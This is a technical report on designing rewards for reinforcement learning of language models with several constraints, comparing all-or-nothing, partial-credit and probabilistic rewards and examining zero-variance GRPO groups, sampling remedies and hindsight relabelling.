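# Pass-fail versus graded and probabilistic rewards in reinforcement learning with several constraints

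## Pass-fail, graded and probabilistic rewards, and how a policy learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. In current language-model training, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with a key, running code against tests, or using a second model to judge whether a response meets a written requirement. Many tasks have several requirements. For example, a technical answer may have to be correct and short, and a candidate drug molecule has to bind its target and be possible to synthesize.

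The designer must combine these separate results into the one number that training uses. The simplest rule is pass-fail, which gives 1 if the output meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The alternative is to give partial reward for coming close, for instance by counting the requirements an output meets or by estimating the probability that it meets them all. The model learns from differences in reward among the outputs it produces, so under a pass-fail rule it learns nothing when every output misses a requirement, even if some came close.

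### From a reward to an update

The policy is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible outputs y, and the trainer samples complete outputs, or rollouts, from that distribution. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over outputs, weighted by their probability under the policy.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that expected reward rises fastest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as

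∇E[R(y)] = E[(R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x)].

The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the parameter change that makes output y more likely. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on y, and R(y) − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the update scales with the advantage's size. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

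The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. *Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on training models to make slides, notes that training therefore never differentiates the reward, so it can come from a parser, a yes-or-no rule or a judge model. A pass-fail reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, but its expected value can still change smoothly because the policy's probabilities do.

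Older methods train a second network, a critic, to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from other outputs for the same prompt. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts, scores them, and computes for rollout i

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of rollout i then receives the advantage Aᵢ. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, works through a group of four attempts at one maths question, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Since all four attempts answer the same question, the comparison cancels out how hard the question was. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller advantages. The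 figures here use the population version.)

The rest of the algorithm controls how much each update changes the policy. The trainer divides each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It also limits the ratio, typically to between about 0.8 and 1.2. Many set-ups add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model.

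In GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves the advantages unchanged, as *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out. Rewarding a full pass with 100 instead of 1 therefore has no effect. The division also gives rarer successes larger advantages. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on visual Sudoku, calculates that a lone success among G pass-fail rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1). With eight rollouts that is 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half the rollouts succeed. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes as a drawback that prompts with only a few correct answers then carry less weight.

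### Several constraints, one number

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector with one entry per objective, and a utility function maps the vector to a single number. In this report, the entries are measured properties of an output, such as a word count, a test result or a predicted binding strength. Each property has a threshold, and a constraint requires the property to meet it.

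The running example is a model writing a technical answer that must be correct, stay within a length limit, follow the right format and contain no forbidden content. The policy meets each constraint half the time, independently of the others, so the full-pass rate, the share of outputs that meet all four, is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The trainer samples eight rollouts per prompt.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, distinguish between averaging the utility of each outcome and taking the utility of the average outcome. The two can differ widely. Suppose a policy meets only correctness and length on half its outputs, and only format and content on the other half. Each constraint has a 50% success rate, as in the running example, but the full-pass rate is zero. Someone who needs every answer to be usable has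 to score outputs one at a time.

Write cᵢ = 1 if an output meets constraint i and cᵢ = 0 if it does not. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on instruction following, sets out the two standard ways of combining such verdicts:

- The all-or-nothing reward is the product c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄, which equals 1 only if every constraint holds.
- The partial-credit reward is the fraction met, (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4, or a weighted version of it.

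A probabilistic reward replaces each pass-fail result with an estimated probability that the output meets the constraint. If qᵢ is the estimate for constraint i, and the errors in the four estimates are independent, the probability that the output meets all four constraints is q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄.

For example, an answer might have 480 words, within a limit of 500, and a format that the parser accepts. A judge model estimates a 0.8 probability that it is correct, and a classifier estimates a 0.4 probability that it is free of forbidden content. With a pass threshold of 0.5, the answer passes three checks and fails one, so the all-or-nothing reward is 0 and the partial-credit reward is 0.75. The probabilistic reward is the product of the unrounded values, 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.32.

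If the same answer is 520 words long, the probability that it meets the length limit is 0, because words can be counted exactly. The product is therefore also 0. A probability of this kind gives partial reward only when it is uncertain whether the output passed. To reward a narrow miss that the trainer has measured exactly, a designer has to soften the threshold deliberately.

Partial credit also loses information, because outputs that satisfy quite different constraints can get the same score. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls this reward ambiguity. For example, a wrong answer that is short, tidy and clean scores 0.75, and so does a correct one whose only fault is being slightly too long. Similarly, the running example and the policy that never passes in full both have an expected partial-credit reward of 0.5, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term.

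Practitioners often follow these definitions loosely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as adding up all the reward components and running GRPO on the total. Its tool-calling task combines a format reward of 0 or 1 with a correctness reward from −3 to 3.

### What "no signal for near misses" means

A near miss is an output that fails the all-or-nothing test but meets most of the constraints or falls just short of a threshold. With an all-or-nothing reward, the exact gradient can still point towards improving such outputs.

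The expected all-or-nothing reward is the full-pass rate. With independent constraints it is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where pᵢ is the rate at which the policy meets constraint i. Its slope with respect to any one rate is the product of the other three, which is 1/8 when each rate is 50%. If correctness then rises to 60%, the full-pass rate rises from 6.25% to 7.5%. An algorithm that could compute this gradient exactly could use it to improve the policy on every constraint. The slope for partial credit is 1/4, only twice as large. For a weaker policy that meets each constraint 10% of the time, the all-or-nothing slope is only 1/1,000, while the partial-credit slope is still 1/4.

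Training estimates the gradient from a handful of samples, and in that estimate a pass-fail reward gives near misses the same advantage as rollouts that meet no constraints. Suppose the eight rollouts meet 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 constraints. The table gives the GRPO advantages under both rewards.

| Constraints met | Rollouts | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
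|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1.00 | +1.63 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.75 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.25 | −0.82 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.00 | −1.63 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the update pushes down an answer that meets three constraints just as hard as one that meets none. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for pass-fail rewards, the GRPO update on one prompt equals the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the passing rollouts and that of the failing ones. All failing rollouts in a group therefore get the same weight, however they failed. With k passes among G rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. In a group of eight, it is 0.33 for one pass and peaks at 0.5 for four.

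A near miss can still gain indirectly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified class of policies, changes in the model's internal score for an output also depend on the advantages of other outputs with similar features. An answer that is correct and well formatted but too long has a lot in common with a full pass. If the group contains a full pass, reinforcing it may therefore raise the near miss's score too, but without one the near miss doesn't get this benefit.

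If the best rollout also missed one constraint, all eight all-or-nothing rewards would be 0, so their mean and every advantage would be 0 too. *VeriGate* (2026) observes that only the KL penalty, if there is one, still moves the policy on such a group, and warns that this can cause drift or even unlearning on hard prompts. Partial credit on the same eight outputs would give an advantage of +1.07 to each of the three near misses and −1.78 to the output that meets no constraints.

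The all-or-nothing reward makes near misses indistinguishable from hopeless outputs, while the group baseline makes the update zero. With a fixed baseline of 1/16, each of the eight failures would have an advantage of −1/16, which still wouldn't distinguish among them. A zero update for this group is consistent with a non-zero exact gradient. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update over many groups matches the exact gradient up to a constant factor, as Bay and Yearick show. Groups of failures contribute zeros to that average, so all of it comes from groups with at least one full pass. How often such groups occur is therefore the first thing to estimate before choosing an all-or-nothing reward.

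### Three things called probabilistic

Work on rewards uses the language of probability for three different quantities, and they treat near misses differently.

**Uncertainty about a measurement.** In molecular design, a trained predictor usually replaces a laboratory test. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses predictors that estimate both a property's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method uses both to compute the probability that a molecule clears each cutoff, then multiplies the probabilities for drug-likeness, ease of synthesis and binding.

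Many molecular design systems score a predicted value as if it were exact. Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, explain that this gives a different answer from averaging the score over the possible true values, because transforming an average is not the same as averaging the transformed values. The difference is large near a pass-fail threshold. If the prediction lies just below the cutoff and the error is symmetric, scoring the prediction alone gives 0, while averaging over the possible true values gives almost 0.5. Averaging therefore gives near misses partial credit in proportion to the chance that they actually pass.

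**A judge model's probability of "yes".** When a language model is asked whether an answer meets a requirement, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to compute a score between 0 and 1, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Answers that score 0.7 do not necessarily meet the requirement 70% of the time, and the score does not necessarily track how far an answer falls short.

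Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how uninformative a model's probability of "yes" can be. They compared ways of extracting judgments from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on science questions, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. Thresholding the yes/no probability gave a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights both classes equally) of 0.449, hardly better than the 0.443 for written verdicts. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.835, so the activations contained useful information about the criteria that the probability mostly did not reflect.

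**A check's verdict can be random.** The reward is still 0 or 1, but the same output can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, running it ten times on each of 50 comparisons at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Its verdict changed between runs on ten of the 50, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, found flip rates of 6–9% at a more random setting.

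Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, calculate how a check's errors change the average reward when the error rates depend only on whether the output truly passes. Let ρ⁺ be the rate at which the check passes a bad output and ρ⁻ the rate at which it fails a good one. The average reward is ρ⁺ for a bad output and 1 − ρ⁻ for a good one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With 10% errors of each kind, J is 0.8. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J as its only measure of noise and finds a phase transition as J varies. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

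Random errors of this kind give near misses no more credit than other failures. If a check wrongly passes 5% of failures, a group of eight true failures has a 34% chance of getting at least one reward. If exactly one response is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65, whether it met three constraints or none. The group now produces an update, but over many repetitions these updates cancel out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) takes this to the extreme by rewarding responses on a fair coin flip, so the advantages depend only on the coins.

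The noise can still be worth removing. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes two changes to how a phone-operating agent's runs were judged. A run had passed if any one of several conditions held, but now had to meet them all, and each run was judged five times. The agent's success rate rose from 72.52% to 77.42%. The changes were made together, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the repeated judging.

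If a judge is more likely to pass an output the closer it comes to meeting the requirement, the average verdict is a graded reward, even though each verdict is 0 or 1. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines two rewards for the same judge, a sampled verdict of 0 or 1 and the probability behind that verdict. The average reward is essentially the same either way, but sampling adds noise.

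## Estimating how much signal an all-or-nothing reward will give

Before training, a designer can sample outputs from the starting policy and count how often each constraint holds. If the constraints are independent, the full-pass rate p on a prompt is the product of their individual pass rates. With four constraints that each hold 50% of the time, p is 1/16, as in the running example. With eight, it is 1/256. The probability that all G rollouts in a group fail is (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, that is about 60% with four constraints and 97% with eight.

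The same formula gives the number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass, which is the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. This is 47 rollouts with four constraints and 766 with eight, or roughly 3/p in each case. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), a paper on self-play training for long tasks, also derives that the group size needed to keep uninformative groups below a fixed share grows in proportion to 1/p as p falls towards zero.

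Changing the group size does not avoid the need for many rollouts. GRPO needs mixed groups, which contain at least one pass and at least one failure. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that each mixed group takes at least 1/p rollouts on average when passes are rarer than failures. With groups of eight, the running example needs about 20 rollouts per mixed group, or about 260 if there are eight constraints.

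The product is useful because the pass rate for a single constraint is much easier to measure than a small full-pass rate. With 64 rollouts, a designer can estimate a 50% rate to within about 12 percentage points. If the full-pass rate is 1/256, however, 64 rollouts have a 78% chance of containing no full pass. Even 64 failures in a row are compatible at the 95% level with a full-pass rate as high as 4.6%, so they don't show that a prompt is hopeless.

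The pass rate for each constraint should be measured on prompts that contain all the constraints, because a constraint can become harder to meet as others are added. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, all checked by programs. The average pass rate per constraint was about 72% when a prompt had one constraint and 41% when it had eight. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline between one and three constraints, so the effect may matter mainly for longer lists.

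### When the constraints are correlated

If four constraints are each met 50% of the time, the full-pass rate can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It is 50% if the four always pass or fail together. It falls below the product of the four rates, 6.25%, when meeting one constraint makes another harder to meet, for instance if longer answers are more often correct but also more often break the length limit.

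On instruction-following benchmarks, the correlation is mostly positive. Xu and colleagues compared the product rule with the results of 14 models, and every model did better than the rule predicted, by an average of 3.0 percentage points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. The average full-pass rate with three constraints was 12.5%, so the rule predicted only about half of the full passes. They attribute the gap to shared difficulty, meaning that in some tasks every constraint is hard to satisfy. All 14 models failed 421 of the 1,168 tasks in this analysis, and all 14 passed 46.

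Vasileva measured correlation between pairs of constraints directly, separately for each model and number of constraints. The average over 601 pairs was +0.067, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the two constraints always pass or fail together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences tends to fail both a sentence-count rule and an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. Only one pair had a clearly negative correlation, but the benchmark excluded combinations that no answer could satisfy, so its results are weak evidence about constraints that conflict.

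Even small correlations have a larger effect as the number of constraints grows. In the beta-binomial model, a standard model of correlated pass-fail outcomes, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair raises the full-pass rate for four constraints that each pass 50% of the time from 6.25% to 8.8%. For eight such constraints, the rate rises from 0.39% to 1.5%, almost four times the product. The product rule is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a few constraints, but it usually underestimates the full-pass rate for many.

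### Why one hard constraint silences the rest

The gradient of the full-pass rate shows how each constraint's progress depends on the others. With p = p₁p₂p₃p₄, the product rule of calculus gives

∇p = p₂p₃p₄ ∇p₁ + p₁p₃p₄ ∇p₂ + p₁p₂p₄ ∇p₃ + p₁p₂p₃ ∇p₄.

An all-or-nothing reward multiplies each constraint's own gradient by the probability that the output meets all the others. The 1/8 in the running example comes from this multiplication, because shortening an answer earns reward only if the answer is also correct, well formatted and free of forbidden content.

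Suppose the policy avoids forbidden content only 1% of the time and still meets each of the other three constraints half the time. The multipliers for correctness, length and format each fall from 1/8 to 1/400. The full-pass rate falls to 1/800, and 99% of groups of eight contain no pass, so the reward would almost never reflect improvement on the three easier constraints.

The hard constraint keeps its multiplier of 1/8, but a rate close to zero usually responds slowly to changes in the policy. If each rate is a logistic function of its own parameter, the slope of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so constraint i contributes p(1 − pᵢ) to the gradient. In the running example, that is 1/32 for each constraint. When one constraint is hard, the contribution is about 0.0006 for each easy constraint and 0.0012 for the hard one, so every contribution is at least 25 times smaller.

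For any reward of 0 or 1, the policy gradient equals p, the probability of passing, times the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the outputs that pass. If passes are rare, the whole gradient is usually small, whichever constraint makes them rare and whether or not the constraints are met independently.

Cabral, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Geometric Law*, encountered this problem in a task with dozens of constraints. They trained a model to turn descriptions of geometric figures into exact coordinates, and a solver measured how far each output violated each constraint. They call it outlier gradient masking when one badly violated constraint pushes the total reward to zero and hides progress on all the others. This happens with pass-fail rewards and with rewards that shrink exponentially with total squared error. Even with a setting chosen to favour it, the squared-error reward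 gave 60% of partly correct solutions a score close to zero.

Cabral and colleagues also prove that, if violations are spread evenly over a fixed range, the share of outcomes with a useful reward approaches zero as constraints are added. A pretrained model's violations aren't spread evenly, so most training runs start from a better position than the proof assumes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small differences between near-zero rewards. With a pass-fail reward, failures all score exactly 0, so there are no differences between them to enlarge.

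### Zero-variance groups and the size of the update

A group also gives no signal when every rollout passes. If the rollouts are independent and share the same full-pass rate, the probability of a zero-variance group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

*Where Groups Split* (2026) treats the two terms separately because (1 − p)ᴳ is the chance that the whole group fails and pᴳ is the chance that the whole group passes. The table gives their sum for several full-pass rates and group sizes.

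| Full-pass rate | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 98% | 97% | 94% | 78% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when p is small, the chance of a mixed group is close to G × p. With eight constraints this gives 8/256, or 3.1%, which matches the exact figure. In the running example, where p is 1/16, it overestimates the chance, giving 50% instead of 40%.

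Mixed groups also move the policy by different amounts, since by Bay and Yearick's identity the update scales with the group's standard deviation σ. In a group of size G with k passes, each pass has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ. Passes make up k/G of the group, so their total weight in the update is (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ. The numerator is the variance σ², so this weight equals σ, and the failures have the same weight with the opposite sign.

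Averaging σ over all the groups that a prompt might produce, with zero-variance groups counted as zero, gives a single estimate of the prompt's signal. For groups of eight, the average is 0.46 at a full-pass rate of 50%, 0.14 at 1/16 and 0.010 at 1/256. By this measure, the running example, with a rate of 1/16, has a little under a third of the signal of a prompt with a 50% rate, and the eight-constraint version, with a rate of 1/256, has about a forty-fifth. These comparisons are rough because the difference between the average gradients of passing and failing rollouts also varies from prompt to prompt.

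Bay and Yearick turn this into a rule for choosing the group size. As groups grow, the average σ approaches √(p(1 − p)). A prompt with a 50% full-pass rate needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of that limit, and one with a 5% rate needs 69. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the update scales with σ² instead. A group of eight rollouts with one pass has a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a group with four passes.

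### Why average success rates understate the problem

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time. Using a dataset's average full-pass rate in them underestimates the share of zero-variance groups, because prompts differ in difficulty.

Applying the formula pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ to a dataset's average pass rate can underestimate the share of zero-variance groups because of Jensen's inequality. The formula gives a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at p = 50%, and the average of the values on such a curve is at least as high as the value at the average p. For example, if half the prompts always pass and half always fail, the average pass rate is 50%, and the formula predicts almost no zero-variance groups of eight, even though every group has zero variance.

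The effect is large in less extreme cases too. Suppose the policy meets each of the four constraints 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. The average rate for a single constraint is still 50%. The full-pass rate is 41% on the easy prompts and 0.16% on the hard ones, an average of 20.6%. From that average, the formula predicts that 16% of groups of eight will have no passes. The true figure is 50%, because almost every group on the hard prompts has no passes and almost every group on the easy prompts has at least one. Compared with the running example, shared difficulty more than triples the full-pass rate but reduces the share of groups without a pass only from 60% to 50%.

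*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with a pass-fail reward for the final answer. At the start of training, the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%, with an average success rate of 32.5%. If every prompt had that average rate, 56% of groups of two rollouts would have zero variance. With the prompts' individual rates, the figure is 90%. The prompts that the model always or never solved account for 80 points of that. The remaining 20% of prompts have an average success rate of 50%, and two rollouts with that rate agree half the time, which adds the other 10 points.

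The 90% may be somewhat too high. The rates come from the logs of a run with groups of two, and with only a few rollouts per prompt, a prompt the model occasionally solves can look like one it never solves. Counting zero-variance groups directly avoids this problem. In a run with groups of four, Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups over 200 steps, and 69% had zero variance, compared with the 32% predicted from the model's average accuracy. This was a single run, in a set-up that raised accuracy by only about three points.

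Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each multi-constraint prompt in a benchmark and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts were independent, the success rate should have risen by as much as 51 to 54 points, but the largest gains were 22 to 24 points. One would expect this if many failures came from prompts that the model almost never solves, where extra attempts add little.

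Other datasets and training runs also have large shares of zero-variance groups. Bay and Yearick calculated the expected share from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 maths problems, each attempted 64 times. It was 59% for groups of four, 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula works well when given a separate solve rate for each problem. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports zero variance in 59% of 16,882 steps in a training run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training.

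Even if you filter out prompts that are too easy or too hard before training, most of the rest may still give no signal. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained one model on single-turn tool calls filtered this way and another on multi-turn conversations. In both runs, only about 20% of prompts gave any signal. That share changed as the models learned, so an estimate made before training applies only to the start.

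A stronger starting model can still waste groups, because every attempt in a group may pass instead of every attempt failing. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* reports mostly all-fail groups with a 2-billion-parameter model, and mostly all-pass groups with models of 9 and 35 billion parameters.

### What to log from the first step

The first number to log is the full-pass rate, for each prompt and on average, measured with the sampling settings and length limit that training will use. Nie and colleagues' untrained model scored 25.5% on the full test set when it always chose the most likely next token. It scored 81.4% on a sample of 200 questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer. The training runs that used groups of four answers cut each answer off at 256 tokens. Sampling, questions and length could all have contributed to the gap, but an estimate of the training signal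 based on the higher figure would have been badly wrong.

The trainer should also log the pass rate for each constraint, even when the reward depends only on whether all of them are met. These rates show which constraint the model fails most often. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on instruction following, tracks both the per-constraint and full-pass rates, and warns that rewarding only full passes often makes the reward sparse. If the full-pass rate on a prompt is well below the product of the per-constraint rates, meeting one constraint probably makes another harder to meet. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, its GRPO trainer already logs the result of each reward function separately.

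The remaining two numbers are the share of groups in which every rollout fails and the share in which every rollout passes. Verma recommends logging both from the first step, because all-fail groups need easier tasks and all-pass groups need harder ones. Their total doesn't show which change is needed. In Nie and colleagues' run with groups of four, the 69% total was 55% all-fail and 14% all-pass groups, so most of the lost signal came from prompts that were too hard. In the MATH run, the total could have risen because the model had mastered more prompts or because it had stopped solving some of them.

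*MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports that zero-variance groups are frequent early in training with several constraints. *Training Metrics* (2026), from the documentation of verl-omni, a library for training diffusion models, treats a share of zero-variance groups that stays above 50% as a warning sign. It also recommends watching the average standard deviation, which usually declines before this share jumps.

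But crossing 50% is not enough reason to stop a run. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that got zero reward on 70% of its training steps and was nearly shut down, although it was learning steadily from the mixed groups on the other steps. In another of Verma's runs, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. Verma advises deciding before launch how many steps to allow without any reward or mixed group, and changing the task if the run reaches that limit.

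## Getting more signal without changing the reward

An all-or-nothing reward measures what the user wants. If most groups contain no pass, a designer can keep that reward and change how the trainer samples outputs or computes advantages.

Direct comparisons don't show that the all-or-nothing reward is worse than partial credit. *Rubrics to Tokens* trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with each reward, and the all-or-nothing reward gave the higher full-pass rate in seven of nine comparisons. *Replay Failures as Successes* used the same models and training data with a different algorithm. Partial credit won 17 of its 21 comparisons, but only one of those wins was by two points or more.

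### Sampling more rollouts per prompt

The simplest remedy is a larger group, although finding a pass still takes as many rollouts on average. In the running example, increasing the group size from 8 to 16 to 64 raises the share of mixed groups from 40% to 64% to 98%, but it also raises the number of rollouts per mixed group from 20 to 25 to 65.

Many prompts that give no signal are still solvable. In *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of a set of maths problems per attempt, but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the group size from 4 to 16 increased the trained model's average benchmark score from 45.3% to 47.3%, but required four times as many rollouts.

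Xiong and colleagues' own method samples extra rollouts only for the prompts that need them. The trainer samples each prompt in rounds until it has enough passes and enough failures, or reaches a cap of 32 rollouts. It then updates on four of them, two passes and two failures if possible, and computes the baseline from all the rollouts. This scored 47.6%, slightly better than groups of 16, but each step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 53.3% to 54.6% and steps took 1.6 times as long. The number of rollouts rose again late in training, when the smaller model rarely failed and the trainer needed more rollouts to find failures.

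A trainer can also restart a failed attempt partway through. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, point out that a fresh attempt's chance of passing is the average over all the ways it might begin. At least one beginning is therefore as good as average, and continuing from a better-than-average one takes fewer attempts to get a pass. They continue from the beginning with the lowest average token entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many.

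Entropy was a weak guide to later success, with a correlation of −0.23 across 600 partial solutions to hard problems. Restarting alone raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes, by 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues achieved larger gains, of 4.9 and 6.8 points, only when they added a bonus for novel correct answers, which changes the reward.

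### Discarding groups and drawing again

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source training system, uses dynamic sampling to fill each batch with mixed groups. The trainer draws prompts, samples a group of rollouts for each and scores them. It discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. It then computes advantages and updates the policy.

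Yu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, adding five changes to GRPO one at a time. The last change, dynamic sampling, gave the largest gain, from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. They report that it had little effect on total training time, partly because the run needed fewer steps. In their set-up, the longest outputs also determined how long generation took, so sampling extra groups added little delay.

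Other results are less favourable. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, DAPO scored 45.9%, against 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling required more computation and held back accuracy after about step 75. It attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove a prompt's correct responses and leave only the wrong ones. That doesn't fit Yu and colleagues' procedure, which keeps or discards whole groups, so the cause of the slowdown remains unclear.

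Filtering also shifts training towards prompts of middling difficulty. In the earlier example, half the prompts in the dataset have a full-pass rate of 41% and the other half 0.16%. With groups of eight, 98% of groups on the easier prompts are mixed, compared with 1.3% on the harder ones. After filtering, the harder prompts supply only about one in 80 of the remaining groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) addresses this by enlarging the advantages of the correct answers that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts, which gives rare passes more weight but doesn't make them more frequent.

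### Choosing prompts the model can sometimes solve

A designer can avoid some of this waste by choosing prompts before training. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from the starting model, then dropped problems with no correct answers or a success rate above 37.5%. They also cite a stricter rule that keeps problems with two to five correct answers out of eight.

Such rules can discard useful prompts when passes are rare. A prompt with the running example's full-pass rate of 1 in 16 has a 36% chance of producing no passes in 16 attempts. The stricter rule would keep it only about 9% of the time. Screening also uses rollouts, and its results go out of date as the model learns.

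Some methods therefore update their estimates during training. One of Xiong and colleagues' variants keeps a running count of attempts and passes for each prompt and gives older results less weight. The count starts with a small assumed number of passes, so the estimate never reaches zero and a hard prompt can always be sampled again. *EP-GRPO* describes a method called GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether to skip it. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts sampling randomness to get more varied answers on prompts that have stopped giving signal.

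A designer can also make a prompt easier by removing some of its constraints. If the running example had only two constraints, the full-pass rate would be 25%, and 90% of groups of eight would be mixed. But a model trained only on the shorter prompt would never practise meeting all four constraints together.

### Rewriting the instruction to fit the output

Hindsight relabelling removes constraints from an instruction after the model has answered. Suppose an answer is correct, well formatted and free of forbidden content, but too long. It fails the original instruction but would have passed the same instruction without the length limit. The trainer pairs the answer with that relaxed instruction and adds the pair to the batch as a success. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) applied the idea to language models by rewriting instructions to match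 the outputs.

*Replay Failures as Successes* adapts it to instructions with several constraints:

1. The trainer samples six responses and gives each an all-or-nothing reward.
2. It selects two failures, favouring high-entropy responses early in training and those that meet more constraints later.
3. For each selected failure, it deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and assigns a reward of 1.
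4. It trains on the original pairs and the rewritten ones together.

Training makes the overlong answer less likely under the original instruction and more likely under the version without a length limit. The model can learn from this contrast which words in the instruction the answer violated.

This method scored higher than the plain all-or-nothing reward in all 21 comparisons across models and benchmarks, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. It still scored higher in all 21 when the trainer selected failures at random, so the gain doesn't depend on careful selection.

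After relabelling, the trainer has to correct for the fact that the model wrote the answer in response to a different instruction. *Replay Failures as Successes* uses the ratio of each token's probability under the rewritten instruction to its probability under the original. When this ratio is too far from 1, the usual limit on it can remove the token from the update. The method excluded more tokens this way than ordinary training did, though it still learned faster.

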